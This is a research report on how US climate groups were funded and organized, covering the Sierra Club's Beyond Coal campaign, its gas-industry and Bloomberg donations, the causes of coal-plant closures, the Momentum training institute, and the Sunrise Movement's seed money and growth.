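The Sierra Club, which later helped the Sunrise Movement get started, organized against specific local targets. Its coal campaign grew out of a 2001 challenge to a proposed coal plant near Chicago, which the Club lost, according to MinnPost (2015), which summarizes a Politico article by Michael Grunwald. Bruce Nilles, one of the Club's lawyers, concluded that the Club should fight every new coal plant in the country. Companies were then proposing at least 150, with encouragement from the White House.

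The campaign was small at first. Bloomberg Philanthropies describes it as having three people in 2002, while Global Energy Monitor's *Sierra (Climate Hope, Chapter 15)* describes Nilles as its only staff member. He started in Illinois, where the Club eventually claimed victory against eleven of sixteen proposed plants. Much of the work was litigation over air permits. In Franklin County, a federal judge ruled for the Club after the developer had begun construction.

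Local pressure mattered more in Madison, Wisconsin, where the Club ran a citywide education campaign in 2005 against an existing plant. More than 200 people came to a city council meeting to demand that the plant close, and the utility soon announced that it would stop burning coal there. The Club's board made opposing coal a national effort in 2006, after a survey of members.

By July 2011 the campaign had 100 full-time staff in 15 states, and the Club said it had stopped 153 new plants. The weak economy also contributed. In 2008 the Club targeted Dynegy, a Houston company that was planning more coal plants than any other. Supporters in twenty states called its headquarters, and a hundred activists went to its annual meeting. Dynegy pulled out of its development venture in January 2009, but its chief executive had already told analysts that very few new power plants made economic sense in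 the recession.

### The gas industry's secret donation

The campaign's early budget is hard to establish, partly because the Sierra Club kept one large funding source secret. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed in February 2012 that the gas industry had given the Club more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010 to help fund Beyond Coal. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the gas company Chesapeake Energy. In the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010, puts the total at more than $26 million. That is about $7 million a year, or more than $10 million a year in 2025 dollars.

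The Club and the gas industry both wanted utilities to burn less coal, and in 2009 Carl Pope, Brune's predecessor, had toured with McClendon to promote gas as an alternative. But local chapters were increasingly worried that fracking, a method of extracting gas, would pollute their water.

In August 2010 Brune persuaded the board to end the funding. The Club turned down another $30 million that he says donors had promised verbally. That was a quarter of its annual budget, and the Club had to cut staff. It also stopped taking money from fossil fuel companies and their executives. Chesapeake told TIME that the decision was mutual.

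Brune says the money came with no strings attached. The Club's board chair was still calling gas a "necessary transition fuel" in September 2010, after the donations had ended, which gives this claim some support. But the Club had hidden the donor's identity, so its members could not judge whether the money had influenced its position. The episode also shows how vulnerable a campaign can be when one donor supplies much of its income, even if that donor asks for nothing.

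### Bloomberg's gifts

Less than a year later, the campaign found a larger donor in Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire and then mayor of New York. Bloomberg was looking for a cause to support, and one of his advisers had met Pope, who was preparing to raise $50 million for Beyond Coal. By Grunwald's account, Bloomberg offered the full amount so that Pope could "stop fundraising and get to work".

Bruno, in *Michael Bloomberg's data-driven war on coal*, relays a Politico report that Bloomberg wanted better ways to measure the campaign's success before deciding. These included maps of every coal plant and details of each plant's pollution controls.

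| Announced | Amount | 2025 dollars | Recipient or program | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | $50 million over four years | $72 million | Beyond Coal | Retire a third of coal plants by 2020 |
| April 2015 | $30 million | $41 million | Beyond Coal | Replace half the coal fleet by 2017 |
| October 2017 | $64 million | $84 million | Beyond Coal and other groups | Advance clean energy in states and cities |
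| June 2019 | $500 million | $630 million | Beyond Carbon | Close all coal plants by 2030 and stop new gas plants |
| September 2023 | $500 million | $530 million | Beyond Carbon | Also halve gas use and reach 80% clean electricity by 2030 |

The Club planned to use the 2011 gift to expand the campaign from 15 states to 45 and from 100 full-time staff to 200. It appears to have done both. Bloomberg Philanthropies reported in 2015 that the grant had taken the campaign to 45 states, and Politico's *Inside the War on Coal* counted nearly 200 litigators and organizers that year.

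Bloomberg's $50 million was a third of the campaign's projected four-year budget of $150 million, and the Sierra Club had to raise the rest. The campaign spent $30 million in 2013, according to the Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal Annual Report 2013* (2013), less than the projected average of $37.5 million a year. If his gift arrived in equal installments, it covered about 42% of that year's costs. The Hewlett Foundation also contributed.

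When Bloomberg gave $30 million in 2015, he led a group of more than a dozen funders, including Hewlett and MacArthur, who aimed to match it. The 2017 money was a response to the Trump administration's formal proposal to rescind the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. Sierra Club (2017) announced the money one day after the proposal.

Beyond Carbon is a much broader program, so its $1 billion should not count as money for the Sierra Club. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael Bloomberg Launches Beyond Carbon, the Largest-Ever Coordinated Campaign Against Climate Change* lists passing state and local laws, supporting grassroots groups and electing sympathetic candidates among the program's aims. US law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates, so money for electing them would have to come from Bloomberg personally or through another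 entity. Observer (2023) reported the second $500 million, which extended the program's goals for gas and clean power.

### How much of the money went to organizers

The 2013 report divides the campaign's spending by type of work, which few climate groups have done in public.

| Type of work, 2013 | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 30% | $9.0 million |
| Organizing and chapters | 27% | $8.1 million |
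| Campaigns | 21% | $6.3 million |
| Communications | 16% | $4.8 million |
| Digital strategies | 3% | $0.9 million |
| Federal campaigns | 3% | $0.9 million |

The organizing line alone was larger than the $5.2 million that 350.org spent in total that year, and some of the "campaigns" line probably also paid for mobilization. The split helps narrow the estimate that mobilization received 8% to 15% of the climate grants in Nisbet's data. If 27% of the coal grants went to organizing, mobilization's share of the climate grants would be about 10%.

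Bloomberg therefore helped pay for mobilization on a scale no foundation had offered 350.org or 1Sky. Unlike those groups, the Sierra Club could offer him more than a century of history, 1.4 million members and supporters, its own legal program and chapters across the country. Its coal campaign had also been running for nine years, and the club could point to 153 canceled plants.

Beyond Coal also reported its organizers' progress as the number of coal plants closed, so donors did not have to judge how much a well-attended hearing had achieved. An AI pause group would find this hard to copy because it asks for one treaty and has no interim result comparable to a plant closure to report.

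### How the campaign tries to close a plant

The campaign first chooses plants that are already in trouble. In 2013 it was targeting more than 50,000 megawatts of older plants, and it planned to concentrate on "the most vulnerable" in 2014. Many old plants needed expensive equipment to meet pollution rules, which gave their owners a reason to consider closing them.

Lawyers then look for a way to force a decision. If a plant has broken its permit, the Club can threaten to sue. It threatened MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, in 2012, and the company agreed in a settlement the following January to stop burning coal in seven boilers. If a utility wants customers to pay for new pollution equipment, the Club can contest the request before the state's utility commission.

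In one such case in 2015, Oklahoma Gas & Electric wanted to raise rates by 15% to pay for a $700 million plan that would keep an inefficient coal plant running. Kristin Henry, a Beyond Coal attorney, cross-examined one of its executives for 90 minutes without asking about climate or public health. She got him to admit that the company's calculations assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the federal government expected to complete at least four that year. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of industrial companies made similar arguments, because their clients would also have had to pay the higher rates.

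Local organizers try to influence the same decision from outside the hearing room. In Omaha, the Club's staff attended every monthly meeting of the public utility's board for a year and a half, collected more than 900 petitions against a coal plant and ran radio advertisements that appealed to the state's football rivalries. The utility then agreed to buy 400 megawatts of wind power, the largest purchase of its kind in Nebraska, but the coal plant stayed open.

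The crowds the Club brought to hearings were small compared with those at climate marches. In the fall of 2013 it brought 1,130 people to federal hearings on carbon rules in 11 cities, or about 100 per city. The Club and its allies brought more than 3,000 to five hearings on a proposed coal export terminal in Washington state. But a hundred people can fill a hearing room, and these people were speaking directly to the officials who would decide.

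It is unclear how much the organizers added to what the lawyers achieved. According to Politico, the strategy "relies more on economics than ecology", and in Oklahoma the legal and financial arguments had the most influence on the commission. It is also unclear how much organizing contributed to the Texas renewable energy law.

The campaign also counts coal plants that have closed or announced a closing date. It counted 150 in October 2013 and 187 in April 2015. The 2015 count was more than a third of the roughly 520 plants operating in 2010, so by this measure the campaign met its 2020 goal five years early. The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* page now lists 390, with 140 still active.

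This count has weaknesses as a measure of success. It includes plants that were still running when they were counted, such as Brayton Point in Massachusetts, which the Club celebrated as number 150 four years before it was due to close. It also gives small plants the same weight as large ones; in 2013 the retirements made up more than a quarter of the country's coal plants but only about a sixth of its coal capacity. Most importantly, it includes closures nationwide, whatever their cause.

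### What closed the coal plants

In 2015 Bloomberg called the retirement of coal plants "the direct result of our Beyond Coal campaign". Energy analysts mostly credit natural gas, which fracking had made cheap. *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019) quotes Hans Daniels, who runs a coal consultancy, as saying that the campaign's effect "paled compared to cold, hard economics".

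*Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) is the best attempt to separate the causes. It uses data on US coal units (a plant can contain several) from 2008 to 2016, when 348 units closed or switched to gas. Its statistical model estimates how much each factor shortened a unit's expected life.

| Factor | Estimated effect on a unit's life |
|---|---|
| Beyond Coal targeted the unit | 24 months shorter |
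| The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule applied to it | 21 months shorter |
| Power plants in its region made high use of renewable energy | 15 months shorter |
| Lower natural gas prices | no effect found |

The campaign had the largest effect per unit targeted, but federal regulation had the largest effect overall because it reached more units. Drake and York estimate in their summary for The Conversation that the Cross-State rule, which limits soot and smog that blow from one state into another, shortened the lives of coal units by a total of 1,170 years. The campaign would have had to target about 575 units to match that, far more than the 348 that closed or switched.

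The 24-month estimate could be too high. The campaign chose vulnerable plants, and some of them would have closed early anyway. The model can correct for this only as far as its data capture what made those plants vulnerable. The campaign's effect also depended on federal rules, and a comparison of separate factors may miss this. In Oklahoma, Henry could attack the cost of new pollution equipment only because regulations required the utility to deal with its pollution.

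Gas may still have mattered, despite this surprising result. Drake and York found that plants closed sooner when gas prices became less volatile, which makes sense because a utility that expects to run a gas plant for decades needs to trust that its fuel will stay affordable. Gas prices also fell nationwide at around the same time, which may have left too little variation between units to detect an effect.

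The Sierra Club's *The Coal Industry is Bankrupt* argues against giving gas most of the credit. It puts coal retirements in 2015 at about 13,000 megawatts and the new gas plants that replaced them at only 4,300, while wind and solar added almost 16,000. But a megawatt of wind or solar capacity produces less electricity over a year than a megawatt of gas, and utilities could also run their existing gas plants more.

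The plants' age also matters. Davis, Holladay and Sims (2021), in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the U.S*, predicted that three-quarters of the remaining coal capacity would retire within twenty years. If most plants were going to close eventually, the campaign mainly changed when they closed. Closing a large source of pollution two years early is still valuable, but much less so than closing a plant that would otherwise have run indefinitely. Closing a plant also does not eliminate all of its emissions. Drake and York estimate that surviving coal units made up 40% of the electricity the retired ones had produced.

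Advocates may have made the most difference where regulators favored coal. Stokes told Storrow that economics alone could not change the electricity mix in every state, and that someone had to challenge utilities at the commissions. She cited Ohio, where regulators had approved support for a company with struggling coal plants.

Even a successful challenge could fail to close a plant. Grunwald writes in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that Oklahoma's commission rejected the utility's plan in 2015 but reversed itself under political pressure. Henry won an appeal at the state supreme court in 2018, but by then the utility had gone ahead with the upgrades, and the commission eventually let it charge customers for them.

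Grunwald now thinks the campaign is unlikely to end coal power by 2030. Utilities expect new data centers to greatly increase demand for electricity, and some are reconsidering plans to replace coal plants with renewable energy. The Trump administration has also ordered a Michigan plant to stay open past its planned retirement in May 2025.

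## Organizer-training institutes that produced climate groups

New organizers on the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign joined an organization that already had lawyers, chapters and a way of choosing targets. The founders of the Sunrise Movement had worked with groups such as the Sierra Club and 350.org, but they wanted to build a different kind of organization. They took much of their method for building it from Momentum, an institute that trains activists.

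One founder, Evan Weber, had already tried to start with a grant. In 2013, he and two others received $30,000 to write a national climate plan, according to *Inside the Sunrise Movement (it didn’t happen by accident)* (Matthews, Bowlin and Hulac, 2018). They produced about 35 pages that relied heavily on carbon taxes. Weber then waited tables and made bicycle deliveries while he tried to promote the plan. The grant had paid for writing it, but not for anyone to campaign for it. A training institute can help with that problem because people who have taken the same course share a method, and some institutes also help new groups plan their launch.

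Activists could learn such methods long before Momentum. Heather Booth founded the Midwest Academy in Chicago in 1973. It teaches groups to pick a demand they can win, identify the official who can grant it and work out how to pressure that person, much as the Sierra Club did in Omaha. Training for Change, which George Lakey helped start in Philadelphia in 1992, teaches nonviolent action and how to lead trainings. Marshall Ganz, a former United Farm Workers organizer who later studied the union, teaches "public narrative" at Harvard. His students learn to explain why they act, what they share with their listeners and what needs doing now.

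Lawrence (2022) writes in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1* that Ganz's work influenced how Sunrise told its story. In *how to grow a movement in the millions*, Sunrise organizer Powell (2024) recommends that organizers train at Momentum, the Midwest Academy, and Training for Change.

Young climate activists also trained at conferences. In November 2007 the Energy Action Coalition held the first Power Shift at the University of Maryland, where several thousand students attended workshops before lobbying Congress. PauseAI has since held its own training conferences. A conference can reach many people at once, but most of them return to their existing groups. Momentum also wanted to help people start new groups.

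### Momentum and the Ayni Institute

Carlos Saavedra, a former national coordinator of the immigrant youth network United We Dream, started a training group called Movement Mastery in 2012, according to *Ayni Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning nonprofits. Mother Jones reports that in 2013 the writer Mark Engler and his brother Paul, a former union organizer, began studying why protest movements so often collapse after a few months. Paul Engler and Saavedra turned these ideas into the Momentum training, and Cultures of Resistance's *Movement Mastery* dates the first courses to June 2014. Saavedra's group became the Ayni Institute in 2016, and Momentum became a separate nonprofit in 2017.

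The table combines figures from the tax returns reproduced in Siviq's *Ayni Institute Inc* and ProPublica's *Momentum Community*. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Ayni revenue | Ayni spending | Momentum revenue | Momentum spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 2017 | 1.10 | 0.69 | – | – |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
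| 2020 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 2022 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| 2023 | 2.14 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.51 |
| 2024 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

Ayni's revenue fell by about $600,000 in 2018, the year of Momentum's first listed return, so Ayni's earlier figures probably include Momentum. The two institutes spent at most $1.9 million from 2016 to 2018 (about $2.4 million in 2025 dollars). During those years, Sunrise planned its campaign, launched, and held its famous sit-in. ClimateWorks had paid McKinsey more than twenty times what the two institutes spent, mainly for a strategy.

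By 2019, Momentum had trained more than 1,500 young activists in at least 30 states, according to a Vice profile reposted by the Center for the Working Poor, Paul Engler's organization in Los Angeles. That is about 300 people a year. At that rate, Momentum spent about $1,600 per person trained in 2018 and 2019, although some of the money paid for research and coaching. Its income from fees and services in those two years was about $345 per person, which only roughly indicates the price of a training because organizations may have paid for some of the services.

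Donors covered most of Momentum's costs. Fees and services supplied 5% of its revenue over the whole period from 2018 to 2024, though they supplied a quarter in 2019. The Ford Foundation approved $350,000 in general support in August 2021 and another $200,000 in October 2023. Together, the two amounts equal about a tenth of the contributions Momentum reported from 2021 to 2024.

Momentum's revenue more than doubled in 2020, and Ford's money came almost three years after the Pelosi sit-in. This timing fits Jenkins and Eckert's finding that outside money follows protest. But many donors gave to activist groups in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd, so Sunrise's success may not explain the increase.

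Ayni's donors are harder to identify. Kindora's *AYNI INSTITUTE INC* lists $4.2 million in foundation grants from 18 funders. The largest amount, $920,000, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and another $400,000 came from a Goldman Sachs fund. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors may be unknown.

Both institutes have stayed small. In 2024 Ayni had seven employees and Momentum had nine, and Momentum's two directors earned about $82,000 each. Momentum's budget overstates the size of its own program. Siviq's *Momentum Community Inc* shows that Momentum passed on $504,000, or 31% of its 2024 spending, as fiscal agent for other projects. Ayni likewise spent $279,000 on fiscal sponsorship, and its return lists a neighborhood group in East Boston as a sponsored project.

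### Planning a movement before it launches

Engler and Saavedra distinguish two traditions of organizing, according to The New Republic's *The Story Behind the Green New Deal’s Meteoric Rise*. In structure-based organizing, the kind done by labor unions and community groups, trained staff develop members and win limited concessions from an employer, landlord or politician. Mass protest, such as Occupy Wall Street in 2011, can involve far more people and change what the public talks about, but it often fades within months. Momentum teaches activists to combine the two.

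Scholars disagree about whether movements can build organizations without weakening their disruptive protest. *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing* (Lasoff 2020), an undergraduate thesis based on interviews with Sunrise organizers, reviews the debate. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people's movements won through disruption, and that building organizations took energy away from it. Aldon Morris replied that Black churches, colleges and the NAACP had made the civil rights sit-ins possible. Momentum's approach works only if organizations can support disruption, as Morris argued.

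The work begins with "frontloading", in which a small team spends months writing what Momentum calls the movement's DNA: its story, strategy, structure and principles. The story explains who the movement is for and what it is fighting. The strategy sets out how protests are meant to produce results, and the structure sets what local groups can decide for themselves. The team does this before launch so that later recruits can learn the plan in a training and start a local group without renegotiating everything.

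After the launch, the movement repeats a cycle. Activists first "escalate" by holding a protest dramatic enough to get attention and make observers take sides. They then try to "absorb" the people who become interested, mainly through mass calls and trainings. Those people help carry out the next protest, which should be larger.

Lawrence writes that Sunrise's planners accepted that 95% of their actions might reach only a few people, because the other 5% could reach a large new audience. This approach makes sense only if each protest is cheap and the group can respond quickly when one succeeds.

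Momentum calls the rush of activity after such a success a "whirlwind". The term comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, a Chicago organizer who held an event for civil rights Freedom Riders in 1961 and was surprised by the huge crowd. He told his mentor, Saul Alinsky, that they should drop their existing plans and guide the movement instead. A favorable review of the Englers' book *This Is an Uprising* in Common Dreams (2016) cites a precedent from the 1930s, when the mine workers' leader John L. Lewis used a wave of labor unrest to organize more unions.

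### How twelve people planned Sunrise

Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash gathered a few friends in Brooklyn and Philadelphia in late 2015. Both had worked on fossil fuel divestment. Blazevic had led a 33-day sit-in at Swarthmore College, and Prakash helped lead one at the University of Massachusetts in 2016 that ended in 34 arrests. According to Mother Jones, many of Sunrise's founders, including Prakash, had attended Momentum's trainings in New York in 2014 and 2015. These founders already had experience and contacts, so the training alone cannot explain Sunrise's later success.

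Lawrence, one of the twelve, describes a year-long planning process that began in early 2016, while Matthews and colleagues describe nine months of planning before the launch in April 2017. The shorter period may cover only the final, more intensive work.

The group first agreed that only the federal government could cut emissions fast enough, although many young activists at the time shared Occupy's distrust of the state. The founders expected Hillary Clinton to be president and planned to pressure her administration. When Donald Trump won in November 2016, they changed the plan to prepare for a possible opening in 2021. They also decided to organize young people, support the progressive wing of the Democratic Party and spend little effort persuading Republicans. Momentum's early trainings had avoided elections and party politics, so the founders took this part of the strategy from Bernie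 Sanders's 2016 campaign and academic work on political parties.

The finished plan had a stage for each year. Sunrise would launch in 2017, make climate an issue in the 2018 midterms and spread a sense of urgency in 2019. It would work in the 2020 election, then finish with mass noncooperation in 2021. The founders wanted 3.5% of the population, or about 11 million people, to take part in the last stage. They took this figure from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent campaigns. The figure is a weak basis for estimating how many people it takes to get a law through Congress, because Chenoweth mainly studied attempts to overthrow rulers or win independence.

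Sunrise's founders rejected one of Momentum's main ideas. Lawrence and Jaye recall in *Understanding Sunrise* that Momentum then thought training could spread the movement's DNA to self-directing groups with no central coordination. The founders wanted independent local groups, which they called hubs, but they also wanted to lead a national nonprofit that would raise money and run campaigns.

None of these accounts gives the cost of the planning. 350.org provided some early money, but the founders' time was probably the largest contribution. If each of the twelve spent ten hours a week on planning for nine months, the total was about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Founders who needed a salary would have required a grant to do this work.

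The plan had its main test in November 2018, when Sunrise activists occupied Nancy Pelosi's office. Most had come through Sunrise Semester, a fellowship whose participants lived together and worked on the midterms. Shared housing was another idea that circulated at Momentum. The sequence below comes from Lasoff's interview with Lawrence, Matthews and colleagues, and *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (Jaye and Lawrence, 2022).

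| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 November | About 200 people joined the sit-in, and police arrested 51 |
| Two days later | 400 people joined a call about what to do next |
| One week later | Supporters held between 100 and 150 local actions |
| Three weeks later | The number of hubs had grown from 25 to over 100 |
| December | 1,500 people took part in a second round of sit-ins |

Without the call and the local actions, many of the people who saw the news would have had no easy way to join. But Sunrise was also lucky that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom it had backed in her primary, visited the sit-in a week after winning her seat. Weber credited her with much of the attention. Sunrise had also learned from online campaigns, including those of 350.org and Sanders, how to hold mass calls and help volunteers start local groups. These numbers show that the founders were well prepared,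 but not how much Momentum contributed compared with the other factors.

### Other groups from the same community

Sunrise is the best-known group to come out of Momentum, so it gives a poor idea of how often the method works.

| Group | Cause | Connection to Momentum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99Rise | Money in politics | Paul Engler's earlier venture, from 2011 | One of several early efforts, most of which "fell apart or took on a life of their own" |
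| Cosecha | Immigrant rights | Early launch from Momentum's community | Got less attention than Sunrise, but was still protesting in 2019 |
| IfNotNow | Jewish opposition to the Israeli occupation | Early launch from Momentum's community | Got less attention than Sunrise |
| Sunrise | Climate | Founders took the training and used the planning method | Became nationally known within two years |

The quotation comes from the Center for the Working Poor's *The Center has had some Organizational Babies*, in which Engler also calls Cosecha and IfNotNow powerful organizations. He does not say how many early efforts collapsed and how many became independent.

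One of the three groups that clearly followed Momentum's method had a national breakthrough. That would be a good record for new protest groups, but the sample is tiny and probably incomplete, because teams that took the training and gave up before launching would leave few traces. Mother Jones also lists Extinction Rebellion, Black Lives Matter and 350.org among the groups Momentum influenced. They should not count toward its success rate, since influence could mean only that a few members attended a course.

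The New Republic suggests that Sunrise did better than Cosecha and IfNotNow because of its flair for theater and storytelling. The groups' political causes also differed. Sunrise could appeal to most Democratic voters and ask their party to act, whereas IfNotNow challenged a policy that leaders of both parties supported.

### Whether trained activists keep participating

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes between mobilizing and organizing. A group mobilizes when it makes participation easy and gets as many people as possible to take an action, such as signing a petition or attending a rally. It organizes when it develops people's skills, gives them real responsibility and builds relationships among them, so that they can take on more and recruit others. The broader definition of mobilization used here covers both.

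Han compared more and less active chapters of two national associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists. The most active chapters did both mobilizing and organizing. Organizing takes more time per person than mobilizing, but it produces volunteers who can lead the next effort. On this view, a training's value depends less on how many people attend than on what responsibilities they have six months later. No published study has followed Momentum's trainees in this way.

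The best evidence, Sunrise's experience, suggests that the training was stronger on mobilizing than on organizing. Jaye and Lawrence describe Sunrise's growth as "fast-but-shallow". They say Momentum promised a hybrid of protest and structure-based organizing but never gave a step-by-step template for it. Engler and Saavedra had done structure-based work, but the training did not include a detailed course on it. It lacked methods that the labor organizer Jane McAlevey taught, such as finding the people whom coworkers or neighbors already trust and running "structure tests", small actions that show how many supporters will do what they have promised.

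Without these methods, many hubs struggled to recruit beyond small circles of mostly white, college-educated activists. Sunrise tried, with limited success, to correct this by coaching hubs and hiring organizers for particular groups, including high school students and Latino communities. In August 2019 its leaders considered turning to local campaigns, which might have given members a reason to stay, but they decided to keep focusing on Washington.

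Bill Moyer had warned of a similar problem. Lasoff summarizes his view that trainers in nonviolent protest are useful when a movement takes off but often lack the skills to sustain it once members start to feel it is failing.

Jaye and Lawrence have unusual authority as critics because they helped lead Sunrise. Lawrence also sat on Momentum's board from 2022, so he was hardly hostile to it. But they may overstate the training's role in problems that their own decisions helped cause. Another explanation is the pandemic, which stopped in-person protests and trainings in March 2020, as Sanders's campaign was collapsing.

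Those events also exposed a weakness of planning everything in advance. When Trump's victory in 2016 overturned the original plan, twelve people could rewrite it. By 2020 thousands of members had learned the later version, and Sunrise had no accepted way for them to help change it. Lawrence and Jaye say Sunrise's decentralized image made this worse. Trainers told recruits that hubs were autonomous, which was true, but rarely mentioned that about ten people directed the national campaigns, fundraising and message. Once members noticed, they wanted more say, but the leaders resisted because they feared that sharing decisions would disrupt the push for federal legislation.

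The Sunrise Movement eventually returned to frontloading to write a new strategy, story and structure. In an email to supporters, it called the result "Sunrise 2.0" and said the process drew on lessons from across the movement. Lawrence and Jaye recommend a larger change, in which members would regularly elect their leaders and revise the strategy themselves.

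## Sunrise Movement's seed money, paid staff and growth

The Sunrise Movement Education Fund, the 501(c)(3) that Sunrise's leaders ran, began as a group called U.S. Climate Plan. Evan Weber, his classmate Matthew Lichtash and the professor Michael Dorsey incorporated it in January 2014 to promote Weber's 2013 climate plan, which the three had written in a Washington office that the Sierra Club let them use. The fund's tax returns therefore go back to before the movement existed.

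According to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, U.S. Climate Plan took in $65,505 in 2015, all from donations. In 2016 it took in $119,331, including $113,255 in donations. Weber was the only salaried officer, earning $18,585 in 2015 and $19,830 in 2016. The group spent $90,065 (about $120,000 in 2025 dollars) in 2016, when the twelve founders began planning Sunrise. Some of that may have paid for the planning, but it is unclear how much.

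Sunrise launched in April 2017 with some early money from 350.org, though neither group seems to have published the amount. Its 501(c)(4) filed its first return for that year, according to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement*. Sunrise's two entities spent about $263,000 in 2017, but only $38,000 on wages, so most of the founders probably worked unpaid or as contractors. They ended the year with about $82,000 in net assets, enough for less than four months at that year's rate of spending.

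### Sixteen staff and about $1 million

By December 2018 Sunrise had about 16 full-time staff and was renting space from the Sierra Club in Washington. Its officials told Matthews and colleagues that they had raised about $1 million since its founding. By founding, they could have meant the incorporation in January 2014, the movement's start in late 2015 (according to Lasoff), or the launch in April 2017. The launch fits the tax returns best, because donations to both entities in 2017 and 2018 came to $1.26 million, including several weeks of gifts after the officials gave their figure. Counting from 2015 raises the total to $1.44 million.

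William Lawrence, then Sunrise's development director, said the group had raised just under $1 million in 2018 alone, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Sunrise Movement is Shaking Up the Climate Debate* (2019). This matches the tax returns, which show $981,199 in donations to Sunrise's two entities that year. Medill, a student news service at Northwestern University, reported over $1 million, which is correct only if it includes about $320,000 in fees for services. One entity may have paid some of those fees to the other.

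Institutional funders supplied about 55% of the 2018 budget, or roughly $540,000. Individual donors supplied 35%, and nonprofit partners supplied the rest. Donations surged in the last seven weeks of the year, after the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office, so institutions probably supplied more than 55% of the money that Sunrise had before the sit-in.

Sunrise set salaries by asking staff what they needed to support themselves. Varshini Prakash, one of the founders, received $24,000 in 2018. Wages totaled about $326,000, an average of about $20,000 for each of the 16 staff, though some of them probably joined partway through the year.

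The staff count excludes the participants in Sunrise Semester, about 85 people who spent several months working in five states on the 2018 midterms. Sunrise asked donors for $800 a month to cover one participant's basic living costs. If all 85 had received that amount for six months, the program would have cost $408,000, or almost 40% of what the two entities spent that year. Three months would have cost half as much. Working full time for six months, 85 people could do as much as 42 employees in a year, more than twice what the regular staff could do.

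### The Pelosi sit-in and the money on either side of it

Sunrise planned the sit-in for the week after the election because party leaders would be setting their agenda for the next Congress, and it wanted to act before other groups. Democrats had just won the House, and Pelosi was likely to become speaker. The protesters wanted her to create a select committee to write a Green New Deal, a plan to rebuild the economy around clean energy and jobs. Reporters were already covering the conflict among House Democrats, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's visit gave them another example of it. Within weeks, Sunrise's Twitter following tripled to about 30,000.

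Dan Weiss, a former political director for several environmental organizations, doubted that pressuring allies like Pelosi would help while supporters lacked a majority. The committee chairmen whose power Sunrise wanted to reduce also resisted. In January 2019 the House created a climate committee that could not write legislation. Support for the Green New Deal still grew, from nearly 20 representatives at the start of December to more than 45 by early January.

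Inside Philanthropy reported that Sunrise gained 1,140 monthly donors and 90 hubs after the sit-in. The 90 new hubs are consistent with the earlier account of growth from 25 to over 100. Powell remembers a much larger jump, from under 10 hubs to over 200 within weeks, but was writing six years later.

The table shows which gifts came before the sit-in on 13 November 2018. Several of the dates come from InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*.

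| Source of money | Amount | Date | Before or after the sit-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for the climate plan | $30,000 | 2013 | Before |
| 350.org | not published | "early" support | Before |
| Mertz Gilmore Foundation | $20,000 | 2017 | Before |
| Overbrook Foundation, first grant | $30,000 | 2018, before November | Before |
| Wallace Global Fund, Rockefeller Family Fund and Winslow Foundation | not published | "early" support | Before |
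| Sierra Club Foundation | $50,000 | undated, reported 3 December 2018 | Probably before |
| US Climate Action Network | not published | 2018 | Unclear |
| Overbrook Foundation, second grant | not published | November 2018 | Unclear |
| 1,140 new monthly donors | not published | By early January 2019 | After |
| Wallace Global Fund, prize | $250,000 | 2019 | After |
| Hewlett Foundation | $500,000 | 2019 | After |

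Foundations therefore gave Sunrise small amounts of money before it was famous. The two entities spent $1.32 million in 2017 and 2018 combined (about $1.7 million in 2025 dollars), including some spending after the sit-in. Lawrence hoped to raise $2.5 million in 2019, and Sunrise received $7.9 million in donations.

This sequence partly supports both theories about money and protest. Seed funding paid for organizers and fellows before the breakthrough, as resource mobilization theory would predict. But most of the money came afterward, as Jenkins and Eckert found for civil rights groups, though in Sunrise's case much of it went to the protest group itself.

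### Income from 2017 to 2024

The latest returns for both entities are for 2024, and the figures come from Grantable's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* and *Sunrise Movement*. Earlier revenue figures come from ProPublica. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, except where the table gives individual grants.

| Year | 501(c)(3) revenue | 501(c)(4) revenue | Employees | Hubs | Main known funders |
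|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.21 | 0.08 | – | – | 350.org, Mertz Gilmore |
| 2018 | 0.72 | 0.58 | about 16 | 25, then over 100 | Wallace Global, Rockefeller Family Fund, Winslow, Overbrook |
| 2019 | 4.26 | 3.81 | – | – | Hewlett ($500,000), Wallace Global ($250,000) |
| 2020 | 19.30 | 7.02 | – | over 380 launched | Packard ($1,100,000), Hewlett ($71,500) |
| 2021 | 14.68 | 4.13 | – | – | MacArthur ($500,000), Hewlett ($350,000), Packard ($45,000) |
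| 2022 | 5.10 | 3.23 | 109 in the 501(c)(3) | about 300 (2022–2024) | Compton |
| 2023 | 4.98 | 2.46 | 71 in the 501(c)(3) | – | MacArthur ($500,000), Hewlett ($200,000) |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 2.63 | – | – | Compton ($5,000) |

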